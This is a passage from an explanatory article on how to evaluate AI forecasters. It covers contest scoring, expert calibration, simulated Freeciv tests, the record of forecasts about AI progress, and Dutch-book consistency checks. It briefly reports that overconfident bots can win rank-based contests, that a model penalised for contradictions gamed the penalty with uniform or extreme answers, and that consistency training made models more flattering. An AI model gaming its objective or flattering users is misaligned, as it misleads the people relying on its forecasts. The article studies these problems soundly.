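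Metaculus gives related questions less weight, so that ten questions about the same crisis do not count as ten separate successes. In spring 2026, removing these weights would not have changed which bots made the top ten. Weighting is not enough for events that affect almost everything, such as a pandemic, and Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters in several separate periods. Each period needs a different starting date as well as different questions, so that an event like the 2024 election is still unknown in only one of them.

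### Bold bets

Linked questions also give forecasters a reason to exaggerate if only the top rank counts. Suppose an election is a coin flip and its winner will settle all twenty questions in a contest. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler picks a party and answers every question as if it had already won. The gambler scores either 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5, which is twice the honest forecaster's score and therefore worse, since lower Brier scores are better. But against any number of honest rivals, the gambler has a 50% chance of coming first.

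A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only if the forecaster wants the best expected score, rather than the best chance of finishing first. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, quoted by Paleka and colleagues, admitted to trying to "maximize my probability of winning" instead of the accuracy of each answer. An AI system can win through overconfidence without intending to. If developers enter hundreds of systems with different biases, one that is overconfident in the right direction is likely to finish first.

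Stories of large profits need similar care. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander reports meeting the founder of a startup whose AI had supposedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. At fair odds, no betting strategy has more than a 1 in 57,000 chance of multiplying a stake 57,000 times, so luck alone would be a poor explanation if the story is accurate. But the story comes from the founder, and a program can also make money by reacting to news faster than other traders, which takes speed more than judgment.

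The simplest remedy is to reward average scores instead of first place. Paleka and colleagues also suggest reporting how much a forecaster's results vary, as investors do with returns, and repeating the test in separate periods. The gambler who comes first half the time would win three such periods in a row only one time in eight. Choosing the bot team on one set of questions and scoring it on another, as Metaculus does, gives less protection because both sets cover the same months. A lucky bet on an event that affects both sets would get a bot onto the team and then raise the team's score.

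## From resolved forecasts to questions that never resolve

The health authority has to decide before its ten-year question resolves, and it will never find out what would have happened with the ward open. At best, it can judge whether the AI system's record on other questions, such as petrol prices and elections, is a reason to trust its 70% estimate. Risk analysts have long faced the same problem, because they need estimates for disasters that may never happen. The oldest formal answer is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed around 1990.

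### Cooke's classical model

Experts answer the questions that the analyst cares about, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. They also answer calibration questions from the same field, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These values create four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

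The first score is statistical accuracy. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, defines it as the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss those percentages by at least as much as this expert did. With *n* questions, *s* for the share of true answers in a range and *p* for the expected share, the calculation starts from

D = 2n × Σ s ln(s/p)

and looks up how often chance alone would produce a *D* at least this large, using the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The second score, informativeness, is higher when an expert's values are close together. Multiplying the two gives the expert's weight.

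Suppose three obstetricians answer ten calibration questions, such as how many women in a neighbouring region needed an emergency transfer last year.

| | True answers in each range | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 59% |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 41% |
| C | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 | 3.0 | 0% |

C's narrow ranges are three times as informative as A's, but they contain only two of the ten answers, and A's statistical accuracy is more than 100,000 times higher, so C gains nothing from being confident. The difference between A and B is less certain. Someone with perfect calibration would have seven or fewer answers fall between the outer values about 7% of the time, so B may just have been unlucky.

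Cooke has data from 107 panels, which averaged 11 experts and 14 calibration questions. In 49 studies since 2006, the combined panel's middle estimate was off by an average of 3.8 times the true value when experts were weighted equally, and 2.2 times when they were weighted by performance. These averages are fragile because a few estimates miss by several orders of magnitude. Cooke also shows that averages of individual experts' errors keep jumping as more forecasts are added. He found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed.

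A fairer test is to set the weights using some calibration questions and check them on the rest. In a 2016 post for Resources, Cooke reports that in such tests on 62 studies, performance weights still beat equal weights on the held-out questions. Most of this evidence comes from Cooke, who invented the method, and his collaborators, but it suggests that skill persists from one question to the next within a field.

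The classical model assumes that skill on the calibration questions extends to the questions without answers. Cross-validation cannot test this assumption, because all the questions it uses have answers. An obstetrician who knows last year's transfer figures may have no idea what the region will look like in 2036. With an AI system, the analyst also needs calibration questions whose answers have not been published, or the system may remember them.

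### Conditional questions

"If the ward closes, will complications fall?" is a conditional question. A tester can score the answer only if the condition comes true, so most conditional forecasts never receive a score. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year ago and found they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully grasp the concept. The experts he spoke to, who are working on a new test, think AI is still behind top superforecasters on these questions but expect it to improve gradually.

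Simulated worlds offer many more cases that can be scored. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on *Civilization* in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, trade and fight. The researchers ran eight games to turn 60, then continued each one 1,000 times with different random events. If a civilisation loses a city in 300 of a game's 1,000 continuations, the true probability of that loss is 30%.

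Knowing the true probability removes most of the luck from scoring, because the tester can compare each forecast with that probability instead of with a single outcome. Distinguishing Anna's 60% from Ben's 70% took about 380 real questions. In a replayed game, one question is enough, because 1,000 continuations measure a 60% chance to within about 3 percentage points.

In the conditional test, 24 models made a forecast, learned one true fact about what happened after turn 60, and forecast again. The correct second answer was the event's frequency among the continuations in which that fact held. Where the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change by so much that, on average, keeping their first forecast would have been just as accurate. Their mean squared error was 0.119, or an error of about 34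 percentage points. Ignoring the fact and using the event's frequency in other games would have scored 0.064, and no model did better than that.

This doesn't prove that conditional questions are especially hard for AI, since no model beat the frequencies from other games on ordinary questions with uncertain outcomes either. The models mostly ran with little reasoning and saw only a written report of each game, while the continuations used the game's complete state. The new test that Alexander mentions should give a better comparison.

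### When a correct conditional forecast misleads

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not help someone who has to choose. In Alexander's example, a person in 2025 asks whether the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the economy is already bad by the election. The Democrats, as the opposition, win 80% of the time if it is bad and 40% of the time if it is good. Whoever wins, the chance of a bad economy in 2027 is 70% if the economy was bad at the election and 20% if it was good.

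A Democratic win then raises the chance that the economy was already bad to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.20), or 67%, and a Republican win lowers it to 25%. The correct forecasts for 2027 are

- if the Democrats win: 0.67 × 0.7 + 0.33 × 0.2 = 53% chance of a bad economy
- if the Republicans win: 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 33%

Both forecasts would score well, even though the winner has no effect on the economy in this example. Statisticians write P(Y | X) for the chance of Y when X happens to be true, and P(Y | do(X)) for the chance of Y if somebody makes X true. Here P(Y | do(X)) is 45% for either party.

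The same problem arises with the maternity ward. The authority needs to know what closing the ward would cause. If regions tend to close small wards just after they have modernised a larger hospital, complications will fall after closures even if the closures do nothing to reduce them.

One remedy is to make a separate forecast for each set of background conditions. If the economy is already bad, the chance of another bad year is 70% under either party, so the false effect disappears. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, far too many for human forecasters but manageable for an AI system. The method fails if the list omits an important influence on both the election and the economy. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but he knows of no study of how well it works.

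### Replaying a game with one change

Researchers can rerun a saved game with one thing changed, which they cannot do with real history. IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research organisation, proposed scoring counterfactual forecasts this way in 2017, using reports on computer-played *Civilization* games. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) revived the idea for AI models in an earlier paper also titled *ForecastBench-Sim*. They copy a saved game, make one change, such as giving a civilisation 500 more gold or a republican government, and let the game continue. Forecasters learn about the change and predict what follows. With enough continuations of both versions, the average difference between them is the effect of the change. Their first trials were small demonstrations.

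Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a much larger test with 475 Freeciv worlds and eleven kinds of change. They compared each model's predicted effects with the actual ones:

score = 1 − Σ |predicted effect − actual effect| / Σ |actual effect|

Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting no effect every time scores 0. If a change adds 100 to a civilisation's treasury and a model predicts 250, the score is 1 − 150/100, or −0.5, even though the model got the direction right.

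All eleven models scored below zero on the main set of worlds. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08, and nine scored below −0.3. Most predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but they changed their forecasts too much, and about as much for trivial edits as for real ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 alone and +0.13 with tools and a manual of the game's rules, so the reports contained enough information to do better. Random differences between runs limit even an ideal forecaster to about 0.39.

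Skill at ordinary forecasts was a poor guide to the quality of a model's advice. Li and colleagues had four models advise an AI player and measured how much the advice improved the player's position. Kimi K3 was the best of the four at ordinary forecasts, but its advice seemed to weaken the player's position slightly (−0.66 points), while advice from Sol (+1.40) and Opus (+1.28) improved it. An authority choosing among these models by forecasting record alone would have chosen the wrong adviser, though four advisers are too few to establish a pattern.

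Models do better when they know the mechanism. In the later *ForecastBench-Sim* paper, Lee and colleagues simulated epidemics among 5,000 people and asked models how many would catch the disease if 25%, 50% or 90% of them received a vaccine. All 23 models compared beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models were generally more accurate. Without a vaccine, however, only 7 of 24 models beat standard textbook epidemic equations using only information from the report the models had read.

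Randomised trials allow a similar test in the real world. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts of a trial that measured how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. Participants were randomly assigned to get the AI, so the trial's result is a fair estimate of the AI's effect, and the forecasts can be checked against it. The trial cannot settle what its result means for the risk of biological attack, which remains a matter of judgment.

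### Accuracy at longer horizons

Forecasts get less accurate further into the future, and researchers can measure by how much in Freeciv. In the June paper, nine models' average Brier score on yes-or-no questions rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, which is slightly worse than always answering 50%. Their errors on numerical questions grew almost fivefold.

The model with the better record on short-range forecasts may be the worse one at long range. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models made better numerical forecasts at 30 turns (a correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy) but worse ones at 210 turns (−0.42). The same reversal appeared in American measles records from 1928 to 1962, between forecasts two weeks and twenty weeks ahead. The more capable models recognised accelerating growth sooner and extrapolated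 it further, so they made larger errors when the growth stopped. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation, but it still followed the trend and gave a middle estimate about seven million times too high.

The reversal may not be general. Merrill and colleagues did not find it when growth was steady, and telling the models that the measles figures concerned a contagious disease nearly removed it at twenty weeks. The November paper, which shares three authors with that study, used new Freeciv games and found that more capable models did better at every horizon. The models' common mistake was setting their upper estimates too low. At 150 turns ahead, 56% of outcomes exceeded a value that at most 25% should have exceeded.

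None of this measures accuracy over decades of real history, and there is little good data on people's accuracy over such periods either. A review of well-known futurists' old predictions, *futurist predictions*, puts Patrick Dixon's accuracy at 10% and notes that most of another futurist's predictions are still too far in the future to judge. Futurists often make bold and vague claims, so careful forecasters might do better.

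When outcomes are unavailable, agreement among forecasters is some evidence that their estimates are not mostly noise, but it does not rule out a shared error. Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems whether colds would become half as common in the United States by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. All three may have relied on the same history of failed vaccines. If they did, and a new technology makes that history irrelevant, all three estimates will be wrong for the same reason.

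### Forecasters' record on AI progress

AI progress is a useful test case because skilled forecasters have predicted it for years and many of their forecasts have now resolved. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 review of the early results. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold standard in 2025, with 35 points out of 42 (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous math problems with a million-dollar prize. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that AI seems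 to have solved one in September.

Todd compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve a problem comparable to a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 94% by September. He blames his early mistakes partly on assuming that the faster progress since 2024 might slow to its earlier rate.

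If the 2.3% and 5% forecasts had been sound and independent, the chance of both events happening would have been about 1 in 870. That figure overstates the evidence against the forecasters, because critics pick such examples after learning the outcomes and because a single misjudgment of the speed of AI progress could explain all the misses. That misjudgment still matters, and nothing in these forecasters' excellent records in geopolitics indicated it.

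Other forecasters have overestimated progress, as in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress on its numerical measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at 75%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that popular forecasts greatly exaggerate the length of tasks AI can complete in real work. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from benchmarks exceed actual task lengths by 33 times at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Forecasters can therefore underestimate progress on test scores and overestimate it in practical work in the same year.

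A forecaster's good record on AI may cover only part of the subject. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026. The scenario's technical predictions, including chatbots that reason in writing and then work as agents, mostly came true, but its predictions about propaganda, censorship and a politically divided internet mostly did not. Forecasters can extend a trend line to predict computing power, but not to predict how voters or governments will react to it.

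### What a resolved record rewards by mistake

Any young forecasting record consists mostly of questions that resolve quickly, and these tend to be about things people measure often, such as share prices, temperatures and sports results. A forecaster can do well on them by finding the latest figure, looking up how much it usually changes in a month and noticing news early. These skills are of little use for a question about 2036 that has few precedents.

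Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* raises this objection to the benchmark, whose resolved questions lean towards short-range topics with plenty of data. Some superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's own survey made the same point. Testers could reduce the problem by publishing a separate score and the number of resolved questions for each subject and time span. Readers would then see that a system with an excellent average had, say, 900 results within three months and none beyond two years.

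### The case that general skill carries over

Forecasting skill should transfer to some extent, because starting from past frequencies, considering how a prediction could fail and avoiding unjustified certainty are likely to help with almost any question. Results from simulated worlds offer some support. Lee and colleagues found that models' rankings across three simulators correlated at 0.90 with their rankings on Metaculus's FutureEval and at 0.86 with those on Prophet Arena, another test on real events, but at only 0.37 with those on ForecastBench.

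Much of this agreement may reflect general capability, which had a correlation of 0.86 with the simulation scores. After accounting for capability, the three correlations with real forecasting fell to 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and the data are too few to rule out zero for any of them. Models can also keep their ranking in a new setting without being accurate there. The best forecaster on real events may still be the best in Freeciv, where no model could beat simple frequencies from other games on ordinary uncertain questions. A general record is therefore fairly useful for choosing between two AI systems, but it is much weaker evidence for deciding whether to believe a particular 70% forecast.

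The health authority could get better evidence by testing the system on closures elsewhere. Suppose ten other regions closed a maternity ward five years ago and have not published what followed. Each region could give the system its pre-closure records and ask for low, middle and high estimates of today's complication rate. The authority would check how many of the true rates fell within the system's ranges, and whether its middle estimates were more accurate than forecasts based on the average change in the other nine regions. Ten cases would expose gross overconfidence like obstetrician C's. To learn what the closures had caused, the authority would also need data from similar regions that had kept their wards open.

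## Checking whether answers are consistent with one another

Collecting evidence from closures in other regions would take months, but the health authority can check the AI system's answers for contradictions the same afternoon, because this requires no outcomes, experts or correct answers. The check tests for coherence, which requires judgments to be consistent with one another. A tester can repeat a question to see whether the answer changes, or ask different questions whose answers are logically connected.

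### Asking the same thing twice

A judge who gives the same case different marks on two occasions must be wrong at least once. But a judge can avoid this by giving every case a 5, so a useful measure has to reward telling cases apart as well as repeating oneself. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, named after the statistician William Cochran and the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau, does this with a ratio:

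index = discrimination / inconsistency

Suppose an AI system rates how urgently three maternity wards need more staff, and rates each of them twice on a scale from 1 to 10. It gives the first ward 8 and 7, the second 5 and 5, and the third 2 and 3. The wards' averages are 7.5, 5 and 2.5, and the overall average is 5. Discrimination measures how far the wards' averages lie from the overall average, and inconsistency measures how far the individual ratings lie from their own ward's average:

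- discrimination: 2 × (2.5² + 0² + 2.5²) / (3 − 1) = 12.5
- inconsistency: (4 × 0.5²) / (6 − 3) = 0.333

The index is 12.5 / 0.333, or 37.5. If the system had given the same six ratings in a different order, say 8 and 3, 5 and 2, and 7 and 5, the index would have been 0.55.

Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, tested the index on two tasks with known correct answers. Twenty students added and multiplied numbers in their heads under time pressure and saw every problem twice. The rank correlation between their scores on the index and their accuracy was 0.46. It was 0.68 for twelve experienced golfers putting towards a target, although the index used only how far each ball rolled and not where the target was. Hitting every putt a third too far would therefore not have lowered a golfer's score on the index.

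These correlations are moderate and come from small groups. With twelve golfers, the true figure could be as low as about 0.2. In both experiments, closeness to the group's average answer predicted accuracy better, with rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.89. A study of aircraft pilots found no link between the index and flight experience, but this is weak evidence against the index because experience is a poor measure of expertise, as Weiss and colleagues warn.

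They describe a high score as necessary for expertise but not sufficient. For example, a teacher who marks essays by their length will get a very high score, because she gives different essays different marks and would give the same essay the same mark a week later.

An AI system with no randomness gives the same answer every time it sees the same case. Its inconsistency is then zero, and the index is infinite as long as the system rates different cases differently. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked one model the same forecasting questions five times, and 95% of its answers were identical every time. Testers therefore need to reword the repeated cases or change the order of the facts, so that the system has to judge each case again.

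### Answers that cannot all be right

Logic allows much stronger tests than repetition. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes the general method. A tester finds questions whose correct answers must be related in a certain way, whatever those answers are, and checks whether the model's answers are related in the same way. If they aren't, at least one of them is wrong.

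The researchers first checked the consistency of chess programs, which play so much better than people that nobody can tell whether their evaluation of a single position is correct. But even a beginner knows that swapping the two sides' pieces and whose turn it is leaves the player to move with the same chances. Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program, rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Its ratings changed by more than 0.25 for about 0.01% of 400,000 positions when the researchers swapped the sides, and for 0.6% of 200,000 positions without pawns when they rotated or mirrored the board.

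Such failures were rare but sometimes severe. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% after Black played it. Searching eight times as much reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A method that evolved positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many of the worst contradictions as random sampling, so a low failure rate on random questions can be too reassuring.

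Fluri and colleagues then asked two OpenAI models for forecasts. The table shows how often the answers broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a question and its opposite, that means the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

| Check | Example | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite questions | Women will, or will not, hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
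| Reworded questions | Two descriptions of the same fall in banana exports | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Order over time | The 100-metre world record cannot get slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities | A given B, and B given A | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Randomness explained less than a fifth of these large violations in a test with reworded questions. GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on the simple checks but only slightly better on conditional probabilities.

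Newer models have nearly mastered the simple checks. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven current models for the probability of every possible state of something, such as which of three faults a pump has. Each model's probabilities typically added up to within 2 percentage points of 100%. Testers now need questions with less obvious connections, and a way to compare small contradictions with large ones.

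### Turning a contradiction into a sure profit

In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti published a theorem that provides a measure of consistency. It applies to a forecaster who must accept bets at the probabilities he or she states. Those probabilities are coherent if and only if nobody can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes the forecaster lose whatever happens.

In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model forecasting a stock's next daily return gave a 40.00% chance of a small loss, a 38.33% chance of a small gain, and an 81.67% chance that one or the other would happen. The last figure should equal the sum of the first two, which is only 78.33%.

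Each probability can serve as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A trader buys a third of a ticket on each part, which costs (0.4000 + 0.3833)/3, or 0.2611, and sells a third of a ticket on the whole for 0.8167/3, or 0.2722. If the return is a small loss or a small gain, one of the tickets the trader bought pays a third, which covers the third owed on the ticket sold. If the return is neither, no ticket pays. The trader keeps the difference of 0.0111 in every case.

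The three stakes add up to 1, so 0.0111 is the profit per unit staked. For any set of questions, a computer can find the best such bets by solving

largest guaranteed profit = max over stakes *b* of [min over outcomes of Σ b(x − p)], with Σ|b| ≤ 1

where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A negative stake means selling.

The profit also shows how far the forecasts are from being coherent. Forecasts of 41.11%, 39.44% and 80.56% would have been coherent, apart from rounding. Each differs from the model's forecast by 0.0111, the smallest adjustment that would have been enough. In the maternity ward example, the system gave a 70% chance that complications would fall and, separately, a 45% chance that they would not. A trader could sell half a ticket on each and make 0.15/2, or 0.075, so any coherent pair must differ from the system's forecasts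 by at least 7.5 percentage points in at least one probability.

Most tests look for violations of a few chosen rules and may miss others. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a test based on de Finetti's theorem is exhaustive. If no Dutch book exists, some probability distribution fits all the forecasts, and no other test of the same forecasts can expose a contradiction. Adding questions still might expose one, because it can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it. Models can therefore be compared only on the same set of questions.

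### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar applied this measure to fifteen models. They chose 100 stock-days, each one company's share on one date in late 2025, and showed the models the share's returns over the previous 60 trading days. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of every combination of ranges, which makes 14 questions. They asked each question in a separate conversation so the model could not see its other answers. Including many variations on this design, the experiment took 365,100 queries.

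All fifteen models gave inconsistent answers, to very different degrees. The guaranteed profit per unit staked averaged 0.0021 for the most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.1994 for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. Their accuracy differed much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Still, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the other models may have learned about the period in training, which would affect their accuracy.

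Seemingly trivial changes to the prompt had large effects on GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts. The researchers added a note from the person asking for the forecast. Mentioning that this person had drunk coffee that morning made the forecasts significantly less coherent. The worst notes, which expressed optimism about the stock or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, increased incoherence roughly tenfold. The 70% note can have this effect because it accompanied every question. If it draws the probabilities of both an event and its opposite towards 70%, they will add up to more than 100%.

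Asking all 14 questions at once had the opposite effect, leaving hardly more incoherence than rounding would cause. The combined questions gave the model no new information about the stock, but they showed which numbers had to add up. It is therefore better to ask related questions together to get coherent forecasts, but separately to test a forecaster.

The method also works for events in the distant future. Andrews and Sarkar repeated the test with questions about a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead, and found average profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077.

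### Ten checks and how well they predict accuracy

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used questions that were more varied than those about share prices: 242 from forecasting websites and 1,000 that an AI model wrote from news articles. They generated groups of related questions from these for ten checks.

Their measure also uses a trader's guaranteed profit, but with a different kind of bet. The trader changes a forecast and earns the logarithm of the new probability of what actually happens minus the logarithm of the old one. For an event to which the forecaster gives probability *p*, and its opposite, to which the forecaster gives *q*, the guaranteed profit is

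V = −2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

If *q* equals 1 − *p*, the expression in square brackets is 1 and the profit is zero. Probabilities of 50% and 60% give a profit of about 0.01, which the researchers treat as the threshold for failing a check. The ward forecasts of 70% and 45% give 0.024. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by 10 points, as 50% and 60% do, but give 0.057, because errors near certainty count more heavily under the logarithm.

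The table lists the checks, where P(A) is the probability of event A. The last two columns show the correlation between the average violation and the Brier score across roughly a dozen forecasters, which were language models with different instructions. A positive figure means forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to be more accurate.

| Check | What must hold | Website questions | News questions |
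|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | The same event gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And, or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
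| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two conditions | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The highest correlation, 0.92, is one of twenty, and with so few forecasters, some of them would be high by chance. But the "conditional" and "two conditions" checks each did well on both sets of questions, which is unlikely to be luck alone. The correlations also depend on how contradictions are measured. When Paleka and colleagues calculated how far each contradiction exceeded what random error would explain, the correlation for expected evidence on the website questions was 0.77 instead of 0.20, and the overall correlations were 0.85 and 0.66.

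For comparison, the forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency therefore predicted forecasting accuracy better than MMLU did, though better models tend to do well on everything.

Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve in 2028. A developer can use the checks now to compare how consistent forecasters are, and find out in 2028 whether the more consistent ones were more accurate.

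### A forecaster patched to be consistent

If consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster more consistent might improve its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program that repairs contradictions. Given a question, the program writes related ones, asks GPT-4o-mini for a forecast on each, and finds the consistent probabilities that would earn the trader the highest guaranteed profit. It answers the original question with the repaired probability. With the 70% and 45% forecasts for the maternity ward, it would answer about 63%. The researchers also applied the repair to its own output, up to four times.

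The patched forecaster became more consistent on the checks it was designed to pass, especially on opposite questions. It did not reliably improve on the other checks or forecast more accurately.

This was a preliminary experiment on one small model, and the researchers tried only a few combinations of checks because repeated repairs are expensive. But Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. The share with large violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% among opposite questions but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% among reworded ones. Consistency on conditional probabilities did not clearly improve.

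By a known theorem, replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones improves their total Brier score whatever happens, which may seem to contradict the failure to improve accuracy. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends the theorem to partial repairs. For the ward, the nearest coherent pair is 62.5% and 37.5%. The repair lowers the total penalty for the two forecasts by 0.01125 in either case, from 0.2925 to 0.28125 if complications fall and from 0.7925 to 0.78125 if they don't.

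However, the theorem guarantees an improvement only in the two forecasts' combined penalty. If complications fall, the repair raises the penalty on the 70% forecast from 0.09 to 0.14. All of the gain comes from correcting the 45% forecast, which answers a question the program invented. The gain is also small. For a pair whose sum misses 100% by 10 points, it averages 0.0025 per forecast, a quarter of Anna's advantage over Ben, which took 380 questions to demonstrate. A repair like this combines the model's existing forecasts and adds no knowledge of maternity care.

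### Why a good sign makes a poor target

A model that understands how events are connected will tend to make forecasts that are both accurate and consistent, so the two will be strongly correlated across models. But a developer who works on consistency directly may improve it without improving the model's understanding. Similarly, hospitals with accurate billing may also have fewer infections because good management improves both, but that doesn't mean a hospital can prevent infections by correcting its bills.

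Training experiments support this explanation. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to forecast better, using questions with known outcomes. They did not train it for consistency, but it became more consistent on most of the ten checks. Violations fell by 75% on the "and" check and by 67% on the consequence check, although the model got worse on opposite questions. The patched forecaster, by contrast, became more consistent without becoming more accurate.

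Dragonevskiy shows how training for consistency can go wrong. He trained a small model to answer factual questions and penalised it for contradictions. Contradictions between opposite statements almost disappeared, but in two of the four runs, the model's answers to simple reasoning questions became no better than chance. The model had avoided contradictions without answering accurately, either by giving every statement a probability of 50% or by giving extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but not with the facts.

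Adding a Brier penalty on statements whose truth he knew largely solved the problem. Eight of ten runs then stayed stable, contradictions remained rare, and accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% without the penalty for contradictions. The Brier penalty requires known answers to at least some of the questions.

Even supporters of consistency training accept this limit. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models on the relations between their answers as well as on each answer. Flattery is one of their examples, because a flattering reply may look reasonable until someone compares it with the reply to a user with the opposite view. But they recommend combining consistency with training on correct answers or external rewards to prevent trivial solutions. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more inclined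 to flatter.

### Contradictory choices

A tester can check whether a system's choices on contested questions are consistent with one another, even though those questions have no correct probabilities. Andrews proposes using a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat, which is the counterpart for spending decisions of de Finetti's theorem on probabilities. Under this theorem, choices made on a budget fit some stable set of preferences if and only if they never imply that one option is both better and worse than another.

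Suppose a health authority has €12 million for midwife teams and ambulances, and always prefers more of both. When a team costs €1 million and an ambulance costs €2 million, the AI system recommends two teams and five ambulances. When the prices are reversed, it recommends five teams and two ambulances. Each recommendation uses the whole budget, although the other combination would have cost only €9 million at the same prices. The system has therefore preferred each combination to the other, which no stable preference can explain.

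A standard measure of such contradictions is the largest fraction of the budget at which they disappear. Here it is 9/12, or 0.75, and a perfectly consistent system would score 1. Andrews reports that in experiments by Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 in each of four areas, higher than human participants in comparable studies. Those tests involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so the model had few chances to contradict itself.

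A third theorem, by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, can be used to test beliefs and preferences together, based on how someone would divide money between investments that pay out under different conditions. Andrews found no study that had applied it to language models. He also warns that the choice of theorem matters. Under this one, preferring a known risk to an unknown one is irrational, but some people would want an AI adviser to have that preference.

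None of these tests measures whether the preferences are sound, so a system that always spent the entire budget on ambulances and none on midwives would score a perfect 1.

### What consistency rewards by mistake

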